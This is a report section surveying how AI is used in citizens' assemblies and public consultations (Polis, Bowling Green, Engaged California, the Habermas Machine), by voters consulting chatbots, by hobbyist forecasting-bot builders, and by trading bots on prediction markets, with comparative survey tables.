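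The closest examples are forms of analysis. In Kuala Lumpur, Chile's Chamber of Deputies presented its work on regulatory analysis, though the IPU's account doesn't explain how the system works or whether it predicts a rule's effects. Finland's parliament told COSAC that it uses agents to search for information, but didn't report using them to estimate probabilities.

The most likely users are bodies whose work already involves looking ahead. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which studies long-term developments, and many legislatures have research services or budget offices. COSAC didn't ask about these bodies separately, but the IPU asked whether parliamentary libraries use AI for research, which could reveal some analytical use. Budget offices publish forecasts of spending and deficits, but they traditionally make them with economic models, so a published forecast is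 not evidence that an office uses a language model.

The IPU could find out by adding forecasting and scenarios to its list and asking which office uses them. It should also ask whether committees see the results before they vote, because a research service could try a forecasting system for years without any member reading its output.

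## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations

Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite a few dozen or a few hundred people, usually chosen by lottery, to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A public consultation is open to anyone who wants to comment. Organisers of both now use AI, mostly to sort and summarise what people say. A few have shown participants AI-generated pictures of possible futures, but no known project has given participants probabilities from an AI forecasting system.

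### Three jobs for AI

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars. AI could sort 5,000 comments into themes such as parking and air quality. It could draft a statement that shopkeepers and cyclists would both accept, perhaps a closure at weekends only. It could also give residents forecasts for each option, such as a 60% chance that shops lose money in the first year. Of these three uses, only forecasting resembles what forecasting companies sell to hedge funds.

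The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 uses of AI from 22 countries. The most common uses were analysing contributions, answering participants' questions through a chatbot, and translation. Most of the projects were one-off exercises, and local governments ran more of them than national ones did.

Nobody seems to have counted what share of assemblies use AI. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* puts the number of deliberative assemblies held worldwide at over 1,000. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* covers 50 cases, but the OECD looked for cases that used AI, and many of them are consultations or websites, so they can't be used to calculate a share of assemblies. The paper also cautions against generalising from them. Some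 predate ChatGPT. The Swiss city of Lugano, for example, used an IBM tool in 2019 to analyse about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles.

### How Polis sorts opinions

Polis is a free platform for large online discussions. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then draws a map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into groups.

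Polis also looks for statements that every group supports. Its measure of consensus multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

*Consensus = p₁ × p₂ × …*

Here *p* is roughly the share of a group's voters who agree, with a small adjustment for groups that cast few votes. Suppose 800 drivers and 200 cyclists vote on two ideas for the town:

| Statement | Drivers who agree | Cyclists who agree | Everyone | Consensus |
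|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a car park | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Repair the pavements | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The car park would win a simple vote, but Polis ranks the pavements higher because both groups support them. A small group's views therefore still affect the ranking if its members vote differently enough for the software to identify them as a group.

Polis analyses participants' votes using statistics rather than a language model. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that such platforms make limited use of what participants write. If someone explains that a closed street would stop an ambulance from reaching a care home, Polis counts only the votes on that statement. Some organisers now add a language model to read the text.

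### Bowling Green

The best-known combination of the two was in Bowling Green, a fast-growing city in Warren County, Kentucky. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could go online to post ideas for its next 25 years and vote on them through Polis, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Sensemaker, a tool that Google's technology incubator Jigsaw built on Google's Gemini model, then grouped the results by theme.

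Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports that nearly 8,000 people contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, and that Sensemaker produced a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Doug Gorman, who leads the county government, told PBS that an ordinary meeting draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy.

The average participant voted about 125 times, so most people saw only around 3% of the ideas. Participants also chose to take part, so they may not have resembled the rest of the county. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that people had already submitted about 5,500 statements a week before the site closed. The final count was about 4,000, so the organisers probably rejected or merged many statements before Sensemaker summarised the rest.

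Google had an interest in the project's success. Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI* reports that Jigsaw and the Polis team approached a local consultancy, and that the exercise was the first public pilot of Jigsaw's new tools. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that the tool saved 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to improve the county's plan. Nobody appears to have published the total cost.

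MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) says the real test is whether the government acts on the results. The county has since published its strategic plan, so the ideas at least reached the people doing the planning. But residents asked for things like parks and public transport, which planners might have proposed anyway. To show that the votes affected its decisions, the county would have to identify a project that it added, dropped or moved because of them.

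No second county-wide round was found for 2026. The same platform was used nationally in September 2025 for "We the People", which involved around 2,500 Americans from every congressional district, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*. The organisers selected people at random and balanced the sample by age, race, party and education, which addresses the main weakness of an open website.

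### Engaged California

California is making online deliberation a permanent part of state government. Its Office of Data and Innovation had run three rounds of a programme called Engaged California by October 2026.

| Round | Who could take part | Contributions or participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from the Los Angeles fires, 2025 | More than 3,000 residents invited | 1,289 initial comments, then 3,977 votes |
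| Government efficiency, 2025 | 247,000 state workers | 2,600 ideas |
| AI, 2026 | All Californians | More than 2,700 people |

In the first round, policy and disaster specialists used generative AI to turn the initial comments into 19 options, according to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*. Residents then ranked the options, so whoever wrote the list had a large influence on the result. Each option received about 209 votes on average, a small number given that the governor's office says the programme gathered "thousands of local voices".

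The state lists many government responses to the residents' five priorities, but some can't have resulted from the vote. For example, the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* shows that in March 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up burying power lines, while residents were commenting on the platform from March to August. The vote may have strengthened the case for a policy the state had already chosen.

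According to QOSHE's *Good news* (2026), the second round covered state employees, and the government is acting on some of the ideas. State employees know which forms waste their time, and a manager can abolish a form without new legislation. Ideas like these may be easier to adopt than a proposal to rebuild a city's power network.

The third round asked about AI's effect on work and the economy. Comments closed on 2 July, and the office then held online discussions with people it had selected by lottery from the earlier participants (California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*). Because the lottery drew only from volunteers, it couldn't correct for who had chosen to take part. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting the effects of AI's use of resources, and setting safety rules. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation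 Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the recommendations will help guide policy, but doesn't identify any decision they changed.

In September 2026, Newsom signed AB 2103, which makes the programme permanent from January 2027, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026). Legislative leaders and a senior state official will be able to choose topics. The office expects to cover its costs from its existing budget, but work for other agencies could cost more than $150,000 a year in total, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026). The office must report each year on what happened to earlier recommendations. Those reports could be much better evidence of the programme's influence than the present list of responses, especially if they give the date of each decision.

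### Tools for officials who read the replies

Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* describes two uses of AI in Engaged California. Staff ask a language model about the comments, such as which themes are emerging, and AI later sorts the comments for the final report. These uses help officials understand residents but don't help residents understand the issue. The office does publish the raw data for anyone to analyse.

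The British government's Consult tool finds themes in replies to public consultations and displays them on a dashboard. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one with 30,000 replies occupies 25 analysts for three months. The OECD reports that in a 2025 test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and sped up the work. But it had trouble finding themes that were not already on its list, and the analysts wanted more control over some steps.

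Using Consult everywhere is expected to save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. That is about £267 for each hour saved, far more than an analyst earns. Either the £20 million includes savings on other costs, such as contractors, or the two estimates rest on different assumptions.

Other tools serve the public directly. MAPLE, a non-profit platform, summarises bills for residents of Massachusetts, where legislators file more than 6,000 a year. In France, anyone can use Panoramic.AI to ask questions about the records of a citizens' convention on the end of life. In a 2021 experiment in Madrid, a tool summarised comments and suggested proposals that matched each participant's interests, and participants felt less overloaded. These tools make it easier to take part, but a person who understands a bill may still not know what effects it would have.

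Faster analysis also matters because campaigners can now produce comments faster. A public affairs consultant used the platform CiviClick to send a Southern California air board more than 20,000 comments against a rule on gas appliances. The board rejected the rule 7 to 5, and agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). CiviClick sells AI tools but denies that this campaign used them. At least three people said they had not sent the comments submitted in their names.

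The comments, whatever software wrote them, appear to have affected a decision more than anything documented in Bowling Green did. In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill against knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person had contacted an agency. The bill would also let agencies treat messages from bots differently from those sent by people. Enforcing it may be difficult, because a tool that groups identical letters may not detect 20,000 that a language model has worded differently.

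### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, drafts a statement that a group of people with different opinions might all accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate.

Suppose five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each writes a short opinion, and a language model uses these opinions to draft perhaps 32 group statements. A second model, the reward model, predicts how much each person would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into rankings and uses them to hold a simulated election.

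To keep the example short, take only three drafts. Draft A keeps the age at 18, draft B lowers it for local elections, and draft C lowers it for all elections. The predicted rankings are:

- Two people: A, then B, then C
- Two people: C, then B, then A
- One person: B, then A, then C

B wins because three of the five people prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, although only one ranks it first. In the experiments, participants ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner, and ranked a revised set. Each question took about 15 minutes.

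*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a fairly narrow majority of participants, about 56%, preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Speed may be the larger advantage, since the AI took seconds and the mediators took several minutes. The groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, which suggests that simply asking a chatbot for a compromise would have worked less well.

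The OECD describes DeepMind's research on AI mediation as a virtual assembly of 5,734 people, but that seems to be the total across all the experiments. The assembly designed to represent the British population had 200 participants, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*.

No government is known to have adopted the Habermas Machine since then, and much of the later work is still research. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people. It argues that a machine can combine thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and come back. Using representatives would save time, but it would defeat much of the purpose of an assembly, because people who send one don't hear the other side. A representative could also misjudge the person it represents, as synthetic respondents did in Pew's tests.

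Some people may not want AI to mediate. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI assisted it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system could produce, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics decline the invitation, the assembly will be less representative.

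### Whether minority views survive

If 30 of 5,000 people write that closing the high street would cut off wheelchair users, a summary of the ten most common themes may omit their objection, even though it could be the most important one. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested for this problem with a dataset that 7,500 people helped to create, and found that language models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Off-the-shelf AI judges agreed only weakly with people, so they could not reliably check the summaries.

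Newer models may summarise better, and tired human analysts also miss things. In Britain's test, Consult reduced reviewer bias. But its difficulty with missing themes is worrying, because an analyst can easily check a theme on a dashboard against the replies but has nothing to prompt a search for one that isn't there. Reading a random sample of replies would catch common omissions. But a sample of 200 from the town's 5,000 comments would include, on average, only about one from the wheelchair users, so officials would also need to ask affected groups directly.

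The Habermas Machine's first statements weighted minority and majority opinions in proportion to their numbers. Its revised statements gave minorities extra weight, probably because people who disliked the first draft wrote the critiques that most changed the second. This suggests that letting people critique a draft protects minority views better than promising them a neutral summary. Respondents to a government consultation usually can't correct the summary before officials use it.

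Another objection is that consensus may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that a machine built to find it may reduce people's freedom to work out their own positions. For example, it might be more important for a council to know that a third of residents will never accept a closure than to have a statement everyone can sign. Tessler and colleagues address part of this concern by noting that designers can change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. But someone still has to choose the rule, and participants are unlikely to notice the choice.

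### Forecasts and scenarios for participants

Simulation is one of the OECD's nine types of AI tool for participation, but most of the examples are tools that generate images. In 2023, Helsinki used UrbanistAI to discuss new uses for three central streets that would close to cars in summer. Residents and business owners could describe a change in ordinary language and see an image of it. Students in Panama used the same tool in an exercise on rising temperatures and sea levels, and a New York group built FloodGen to show what floods could do to the city.

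These images are scenario tools only in a limited sense. A picture of a flooded street can make the danger easier to imagine, but it doesn't show the likelihood of such a flood by 2040 or how much a new sea wall would reduce that likelihood. The OECD doesn't report whether the images changed anyone's opinion or improved a decision.

Governments in OECD countries use AI to make predictions, explore future scenarios and compare policies. Officials may therefore have forecasts about a decision when the people they consult on it have none. The OECD doesn't report how often these forecasts come from language models, and older statistical models probably produce many of them.

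The Los Angeles exercise shows where a forecast could have helped. Average support for burying power lines "whenever possible" was 92%, but the published description of the option omits the cost and how long the work would delay rebuilding. *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (Weinberg, 2025) describes such short, text-based exercises as generally insufficient for complex trade-offs and recommends scenarios that illustrate the consequences of different choices. This criticism comes from someone who works with Carnegie California, a partner in the programme.

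An assembly could ask an AI forecasting system how likely crews are to finish burying the lines by 2030, and how likely another major fire is with and without the work. Choosing the questions would be harder than getting the forecasts. An official who favoured the project could ask only about fires, and an opponent only about delays. Participants might also trust a precise-looking figure such as 37% more than a careful expert who admits to being unsure. Letting participants choose some of the questions and hear an expert challenge the answers would reduce both problems.

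Organisers could test the effect of forecasts without much disruption, since assemblies usually split into small groups. They could give a random half of the groups forecasts along with the ordinary briefing. Researchers could then compare what the groups recommended, how well they understood the trade-offs and whether they trusted the process. We found no published experiment of this kind.

Recent assemblies have more often discussed AI than received forecasts from it. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents in Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations. Another 30 people are due to meet in Central Oregon in December 2026 to recommend how the public should take part in decisions about AI, according to Cascade Business News' *Central Oregon Civic Action Project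 Accepting Applications for AI-Focused Civic Assembly*. The Oregon participants could reasonably ask to see any forecasts officials use when deciding whether to approve a data centre.

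## Citizens as voters, forecasters and traders

About half of American adults now use chatbots, though only 8% were using them for information about the 2026 midterms. A few hobbyists build forecasting bots that compete with those of specialist companies. Many more people encounter automated traders on prediction markets, where most small traders lose money.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

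In February 2026, 49% of 5,119 American adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots, and 13% said they use them to get news (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). A smaller share, 8%, said they ask chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to Pew's mid-October survey of 5,273 adults, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

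Other American surveys find more political use. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of 1,892 registered voters surveyed in May said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. The share of all adults who do so may be lower, because registered voters care more about politics than adults in general and some people don't follow through on their plans.

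Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56% of 1,000 adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The implied 44% who do is hard to believe if only 49% use chatbots at all. Verasight asked for people's reasons "when using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics", which may have led some who rarely do so to pick a reason anyway.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots to research political issues around the 2024 general election. For the 2026 elections, the newsletter Anchor Change reports that one in five adults used a chatbot or AI search to find information. Part of the increase probably comes from counting AI search, which puts a machine-written summary above the usual links. Six in ten Americans read such summaries, so a survey that includes AI search will find far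 more users.

The Reuters Institute's annual study of news habits is the widest survey, covering almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Press Gazette (2026) adds that this use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots at all | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
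| US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots to get news | 13% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| People in 48 markets, 2026 | Used a chatbot for news in the past week | 10% | University of Oxford |
| US registered voters, May 2026 | Plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% | Caucus AI |
| US adults, October 2026 | Use chatbots for election information | 8% | Pew Research Center |
| UK adults, 2026 elections | Used a chatbot or AI search for election information | About 20% | Anchor Change |

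### Looking up facts and weighing consequences

Most Americans who used chatbots for the midterms were looking up information. Among the 8% of adults who used them this way, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 71% were checking claims they had heard elsewhere, and 65% asked about candidates' lives and careers. Only 40% wanted suggestions about how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults, or roughly eight million people.

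A chatbot's voting suggestion can involve little more than matching a voter's views to the candidates' records. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and is on the left on immigration. ChatGPT compared the Senate candidates' records with these preferences. It had less information about the Democrat, who had published little detail on immigration.

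This is analytical use, because a vote depended on it. But Johnson was comparing candidates' positions, which don't show what would happen if a candidate won. A voter weighing consequences might ask whether a promised tax cut is likely to pass and how it would affect local schools. Pew's list had no such item, so the number of people who ask such questions is unknown.

A Los Angeles voter came closer to asking for a forecast when she asked Claude to help her stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who briefly looked likely to finish in the top two in the mayoral primary (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member.

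Whether that was good advice depends on how the candidates were likely to finish. If Bass was almost certain to advance and Raman was competing with Pratt for second place, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out. Bass and Raman both advanced, so the choice did no harm.

In Verasight's survey, 63% of respondents said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence on people at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings. That would make the voter more confident without teaching them much.

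Chatbots also still get some election facts wrong. In October, researchers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven popular AI products real voters' questions. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step.

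The results varied more by product than by question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had collected some answers through its software interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared those answers with ones from the ordinary website and found similar results.

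### Age and income

Americans who are young or well-off are the most likely to use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 use them, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The rate is 41% among people with lower incomes, 49% among those with middle incomes and 66% among those with upper incomes. Their table doesn't break down users by education. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate, unlike the two parties' consultants.

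The age gap in using chatbots for election information is smaller among people who already use chatbots. In October, 11% of adults under 50 were using them for this purpose, compared with 4% of older adults. But 63% of the younger group use chatbots at all, compared with only about a third of the older group. So about one in six younger chatbot users used them for election information, as did about one in eight older users.

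Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use chatbots, and fewer than a third said the same about not knowing how to use one. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Cost probably isn't what keeps most people away, since the main chatbots have free versions.

### Hobbyists who build their own forecasters

A few citizens have gone well beyond asking a chatbot and built their own forecasting bots. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists, including two of the top three. The other three in the top ten were apparently the companies Preseen, Mantic and Cassi. The prize pool was only $50,000, so few people can have entered for the money alone.

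A hobbyist built the winning bot, GreeneiBot2. It searches several news and research services at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines repeated forecasts. Like a start-up, the hobbyist rents language models from the companies that make them. Hobbyists can compete because they don't have to pay to train the model themselves, which is the most expensive part of a forecasting system.

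Bot makers can also copy one another. The winner's code isn't public, but anyone can download and change nostreambot, which came 11th. It sends the same question to several models and takes the median of their forecasts. The bot's maker, Jan Flatley-Feldman, included Grok because its forecasts differ from those of the other models. Metaculus also publishes the code and the prompt for its own bots, the best of which came 18th out of 173.

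The order within the top ten was partly luck. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, a spread of 5.7 points, while the confidence intervals around those scores averaged about 8.5 points wide. The tournament therefore shows that a company's resources gave it no clear advantage, but not that hobbyists are better than companies.

The Metaculus bot results also show very little about the public. Outsiders entered 111 bots, and their makers had to be able to program, or at least to direct an AI tool that could. Metaculus wrote the questions, with precise rules for deciding the answers, whereas a tenant who wonders whether to move before the rent goes up first has to turn that worry into a question. The results don't show whether the bot makers use their forecasts for their own decisions, or whether anyone else uses them.

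### How $35 became $1.9 million

Ordinary people are more likely to encounter a forecasting bot on a prediction market. A contract on Kalshi or Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. A trader who has good reason to think the chance is 60% can expect to make 20 cents on each contract.

Theo Summer, who co-founded Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times. That is a gain of about 54,000-fold, or a doubling roughly every two weeks. Another seven months at the same rate would produce about $100 billion. By comparison, trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket totaled $24.2 billion in April 2026, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026).

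Such growth has to stop because each mispriced contract can absorb only a little money. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, and other traders are offering 5,000 contracts at each of four prices:

| Price | Expected profit per contract | Expected profit on 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 20 cents | $1,000 |
| 45 cents | 15 cents | $750 |
| 50 cents | 10 cents | $500 |
| 55 cents | 5 cents | $250 |

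Buying all of them costs $9,500 and brings an expected profit of $2,500. Someone with $10 million could make no more, because the price would then have reached 60 cents. A bot has an advantage because it can look for such errors in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need several hours for each.

Summer gave Astral Codex Ten much the same explanation, saying that the AI had already made the easy profits on Kalshi and that other people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. FutureSearch's far smaller gains on Kalshi are consistent with this explanation.

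Prices from past elections also suggest that the easiest profits are in small markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what traders would have earned if they had followed well-known statistical election models. In the presidential contests, where people traded more than $200 million on Kalshi, none of the models would have made money. In individual House districts, where Kalshi's contracts were six days old and had attracted little money, a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's model would have earned 58 cents per dollar. The evidence is limited because a single national swing can decide many districts at once.

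Summer's result also became known because it was extreme, and nobody has counted the people who gave $35 to a bot and lost it.

### Who makes the money

Polymarket's trades are on a public ledger, so researchers can calculate each account's profits without knowing who owns it. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino examined about two million accounts active since the beginning of 2025. They counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades a day on the days it was active or made at least 1,000 trades in total.

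As a group, these accounts gained $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that each made over $100,000. More than half of the bots lost money.

Profits are just as concentrated over a longer period. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026) and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. About 69% of users lost money, according to Silverman and colleagues' account of the research. Some of the researchers later put the profitable share at about 40% in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), which doesn't quite match the 69% figure.

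Most Polymarket users' losses are small. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) follows 11,989 accounts over six weeks in May and June. The typical user made 46 trades and roughly broke even. Among the most active accounts, with at least 1,000 trades each, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained that much.

Kalshi doesn't publish results for individual accounts, so the Roosevelt Institute estimated the losses of "takers", who accept a price that someone else has offered. It estimated that they lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, or about 1.8% of the money traded. Almost two-thirds of the losses came from sports. The institute treats takers as ordinary users, but professionals also accept good offers. The data company that supplied the figures has since put them behind a $40,000 paywall.

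### Whether bots win by forecasting

Many bots make money without forecasting anything, so these figures don't show that AI forecasts better than people do. If "yes" costs 45 cents and "no" costs 50 cents, a bot can buy both for 95 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* reports that traders made about $40 million in a year by exploiting such mismatches, and that the biggest accounts appeared to be bots.

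Others earn the difference between buying and selling prices. A bot that offers to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52 makes 4 cents whenever one person sells to it and another buys from it, even if it has no information about the event. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly posted such offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers.

Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes how Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor, tried to separate forecasting skill from trading skill in 222 million trades. Small traders picked the right side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The bots typically bought more than eight days before a market closed. Casual traders bought about three days before, when the price had often already moved. Someone who pays 85 cents for a contract that pays $1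 has to be right 85% of the time to break even.

A trader who is right half the time isn't necessarily a poor forecaster. Someone who pays 10 cents for contracts and wins on 20% of them is usually wrong but doubles their money. Della Vedova therefore compared each group's accuracy with the accuracy implied by the prices, and no group beat that benchmark.

A study of 1.7 million accounts found more evidence of forecasting skill. Gomez-Cram, one of the researchers, writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts made steady profits and that their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. LeCompte (2026) reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of the skilled traders remained skilled when the researchers checked them on later data. Both findings could be true, since a small group of good forecasters would barely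 affect the average of a much larger group of bots.

None of these studies identifies which accounts use language models. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes a surge in AI bots that forecast from news, but does not say how many there are. The studies also cannot separate the profits of trading firms from those of individuals with good software. The Roosevelt Institute cites a Wall Street Journal report on one firm that spends over $200,000 a year on data and AI, which suggests that some of the largest winners are businesses.

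### Whether AI will crowd out small traders

Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told the news agency AFP (via The Straits Times) that prediction markets "will soon just be dominated by AI forecasting systems". He thinks that by then it may be too late for people without expensive AI tools to profit. Preseen sells forecasts, so it benefits if traders worry about being left behind.

The prediction is plausible for profits, but most small traders make none. The few who beat the market through careful research have the most to lose, because a bot can now do similar research on many more questions. Losing money doesn't seem to stop the others from trading. Trading volume on the two markets grew more than thirteenfold in the year to April 2026, and much of it is sports betting, which people may enjoy even when they lose.

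The price of the tools is a weaker reason to expect small traders to lose out, because hobbyists match the companies in tournaments and a single forecast can cost a few dollars. Robinhood, a large American trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026). But as with hedge funds, an advantage that everyone shares soon disappears, so small traders could have excellent forecasts and still lose to faster traders.

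### What everyone else gets from the prices

A trader who corrects a wrong price also gives everyone else a better estimate, which they can look up for free. The prices are already fairly reliable. Contracts priced at 35 cents on Polymarket have paid out about 35% of the time, according to Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less*. Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that, one day before companies announced their earnings, the markets correctly predicted about 78% of the results, compared with about 62% for Wall Street analysts.

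If AI systems remove the remaining pricing errors, citizens who never trade could benefit more than those who do. Gomez-Cram points out that most traders' losses pay for accurate prices, because that money goes to the skilled minority. If ordinary traders left, there would be less reward for correcting prices.

There is little sign so far that bots have made prices in useful prediction markets more accurate. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, writing in Asterisk (2026), reviewed about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and judged only 6,797 potentially useful to anyone but gamblers. The accuracy of those markets improved until early 2025 and then stalled. The questions may have become harder, and the typical useful market now attracts less money than it did in late 2024. Schwarz sells forecasts that compete with these markets.

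Heavy use of similar models could introduce a new kind of error, because combining forecasts helps little when they share the same mistakes. A standard formula for the number of forecasters that a group is really worth is

*N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

where *N* is the number of forecasters and *ρ* is how strongly their errors are correlated. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the group is worth fewer than two independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten simulated traders who all used the same small language model tended to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. That model dates from 2024, and real markets contain a mixture of models and people, so the problem is probably milder there. Still, Mantic found that even models from rival companies can make very similar predictions.

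Most people who benefit from prediction market prices will probably never visit one of the markets. Schwarz finds the clearest demand for markets on risks such as war, whose odds news organisations quote to their readers. Less exciting subjects get less attention, and Kalshi's early markets on Covid cases averaged only $8,000 in trading. One put the chance of German infections reaching a certain level at 3%, and they then reached it.

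Market prices are also a poor guide to how to vote. They can show who is likely to win, but a voter choosing between two candidates for mayor would want to know how likely rents are to rise under each. Metaculus has tried "conditional" questions of this type, but Schwarz reports that hardly anyone has used the answers. The voter could also ask a chatbot and get a reply within seconds, but no known study has measured how accurate such replies are.

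## How uptake compares across the groups and why it differs

Everyday use of language models is now so common among finance and political professionals that it differs little between groups. The groups differ more clearly in their use of forecasting systems, synthetic respondents and agentic tools, but there is the least evidence on these tools.

Two surveys of individuals inside public bodies allow a fairer comparison than figures for whole parliaments. The advisory firm Penta surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 69% of the Republicans and 57% of the Democrats use AI daily. In France, half of 518 parliamentary assistants used AI daily in early 2026, and about another third used it at least weekly, according to Notizie.it's *Come l’intelligenza artificiale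 sta cambiando il lavoro parlamentare* (2026).

An empty cell in the table means that no known survey has measured that level of use.

| Who was counted | Run by, date and sample | General use | Analytical use | Purpose-built use | Decision use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund managers (respondents) | AIMA, first half of 2025, 150 | 95% | 46% | | 3% |
| McKinsey staff (people) | McKinsey, June 2025, 43,000 employees | Over 75% monthly | | | |
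| US political consultants (people) | AAPC, March 2026, 213 | 83% weekly | 37% | 9% | |
| Government affairs professionals (people) | FiscalNote, 2025 (nearly 1,000) and 2026 (181) | 89% (2025) | 33% (2026) | | |
| US federal policymakers and senior staff (people) | Penta, via Axios, April 2026, 2,060 | 57% to 69% daily | 27% | | |
| French parliamentary assistants (people) | Internal National Assembly survey, via Notizie.it, February to March 2026, 518 | About 83% weekly | | | |
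| Parliaments worldwide (institutions) | IPU, 2026, preliminary | 88% | | | |
| European parliaments (institutions) | COSAC, early 2026, 36 | 75% | 44% | | |
| Citizens' assemblies (projects) | | | | | |
| US adults (people) | Pew Research Center, February (5,119) and October 2026 (5,273) | 49% | 3% | | |

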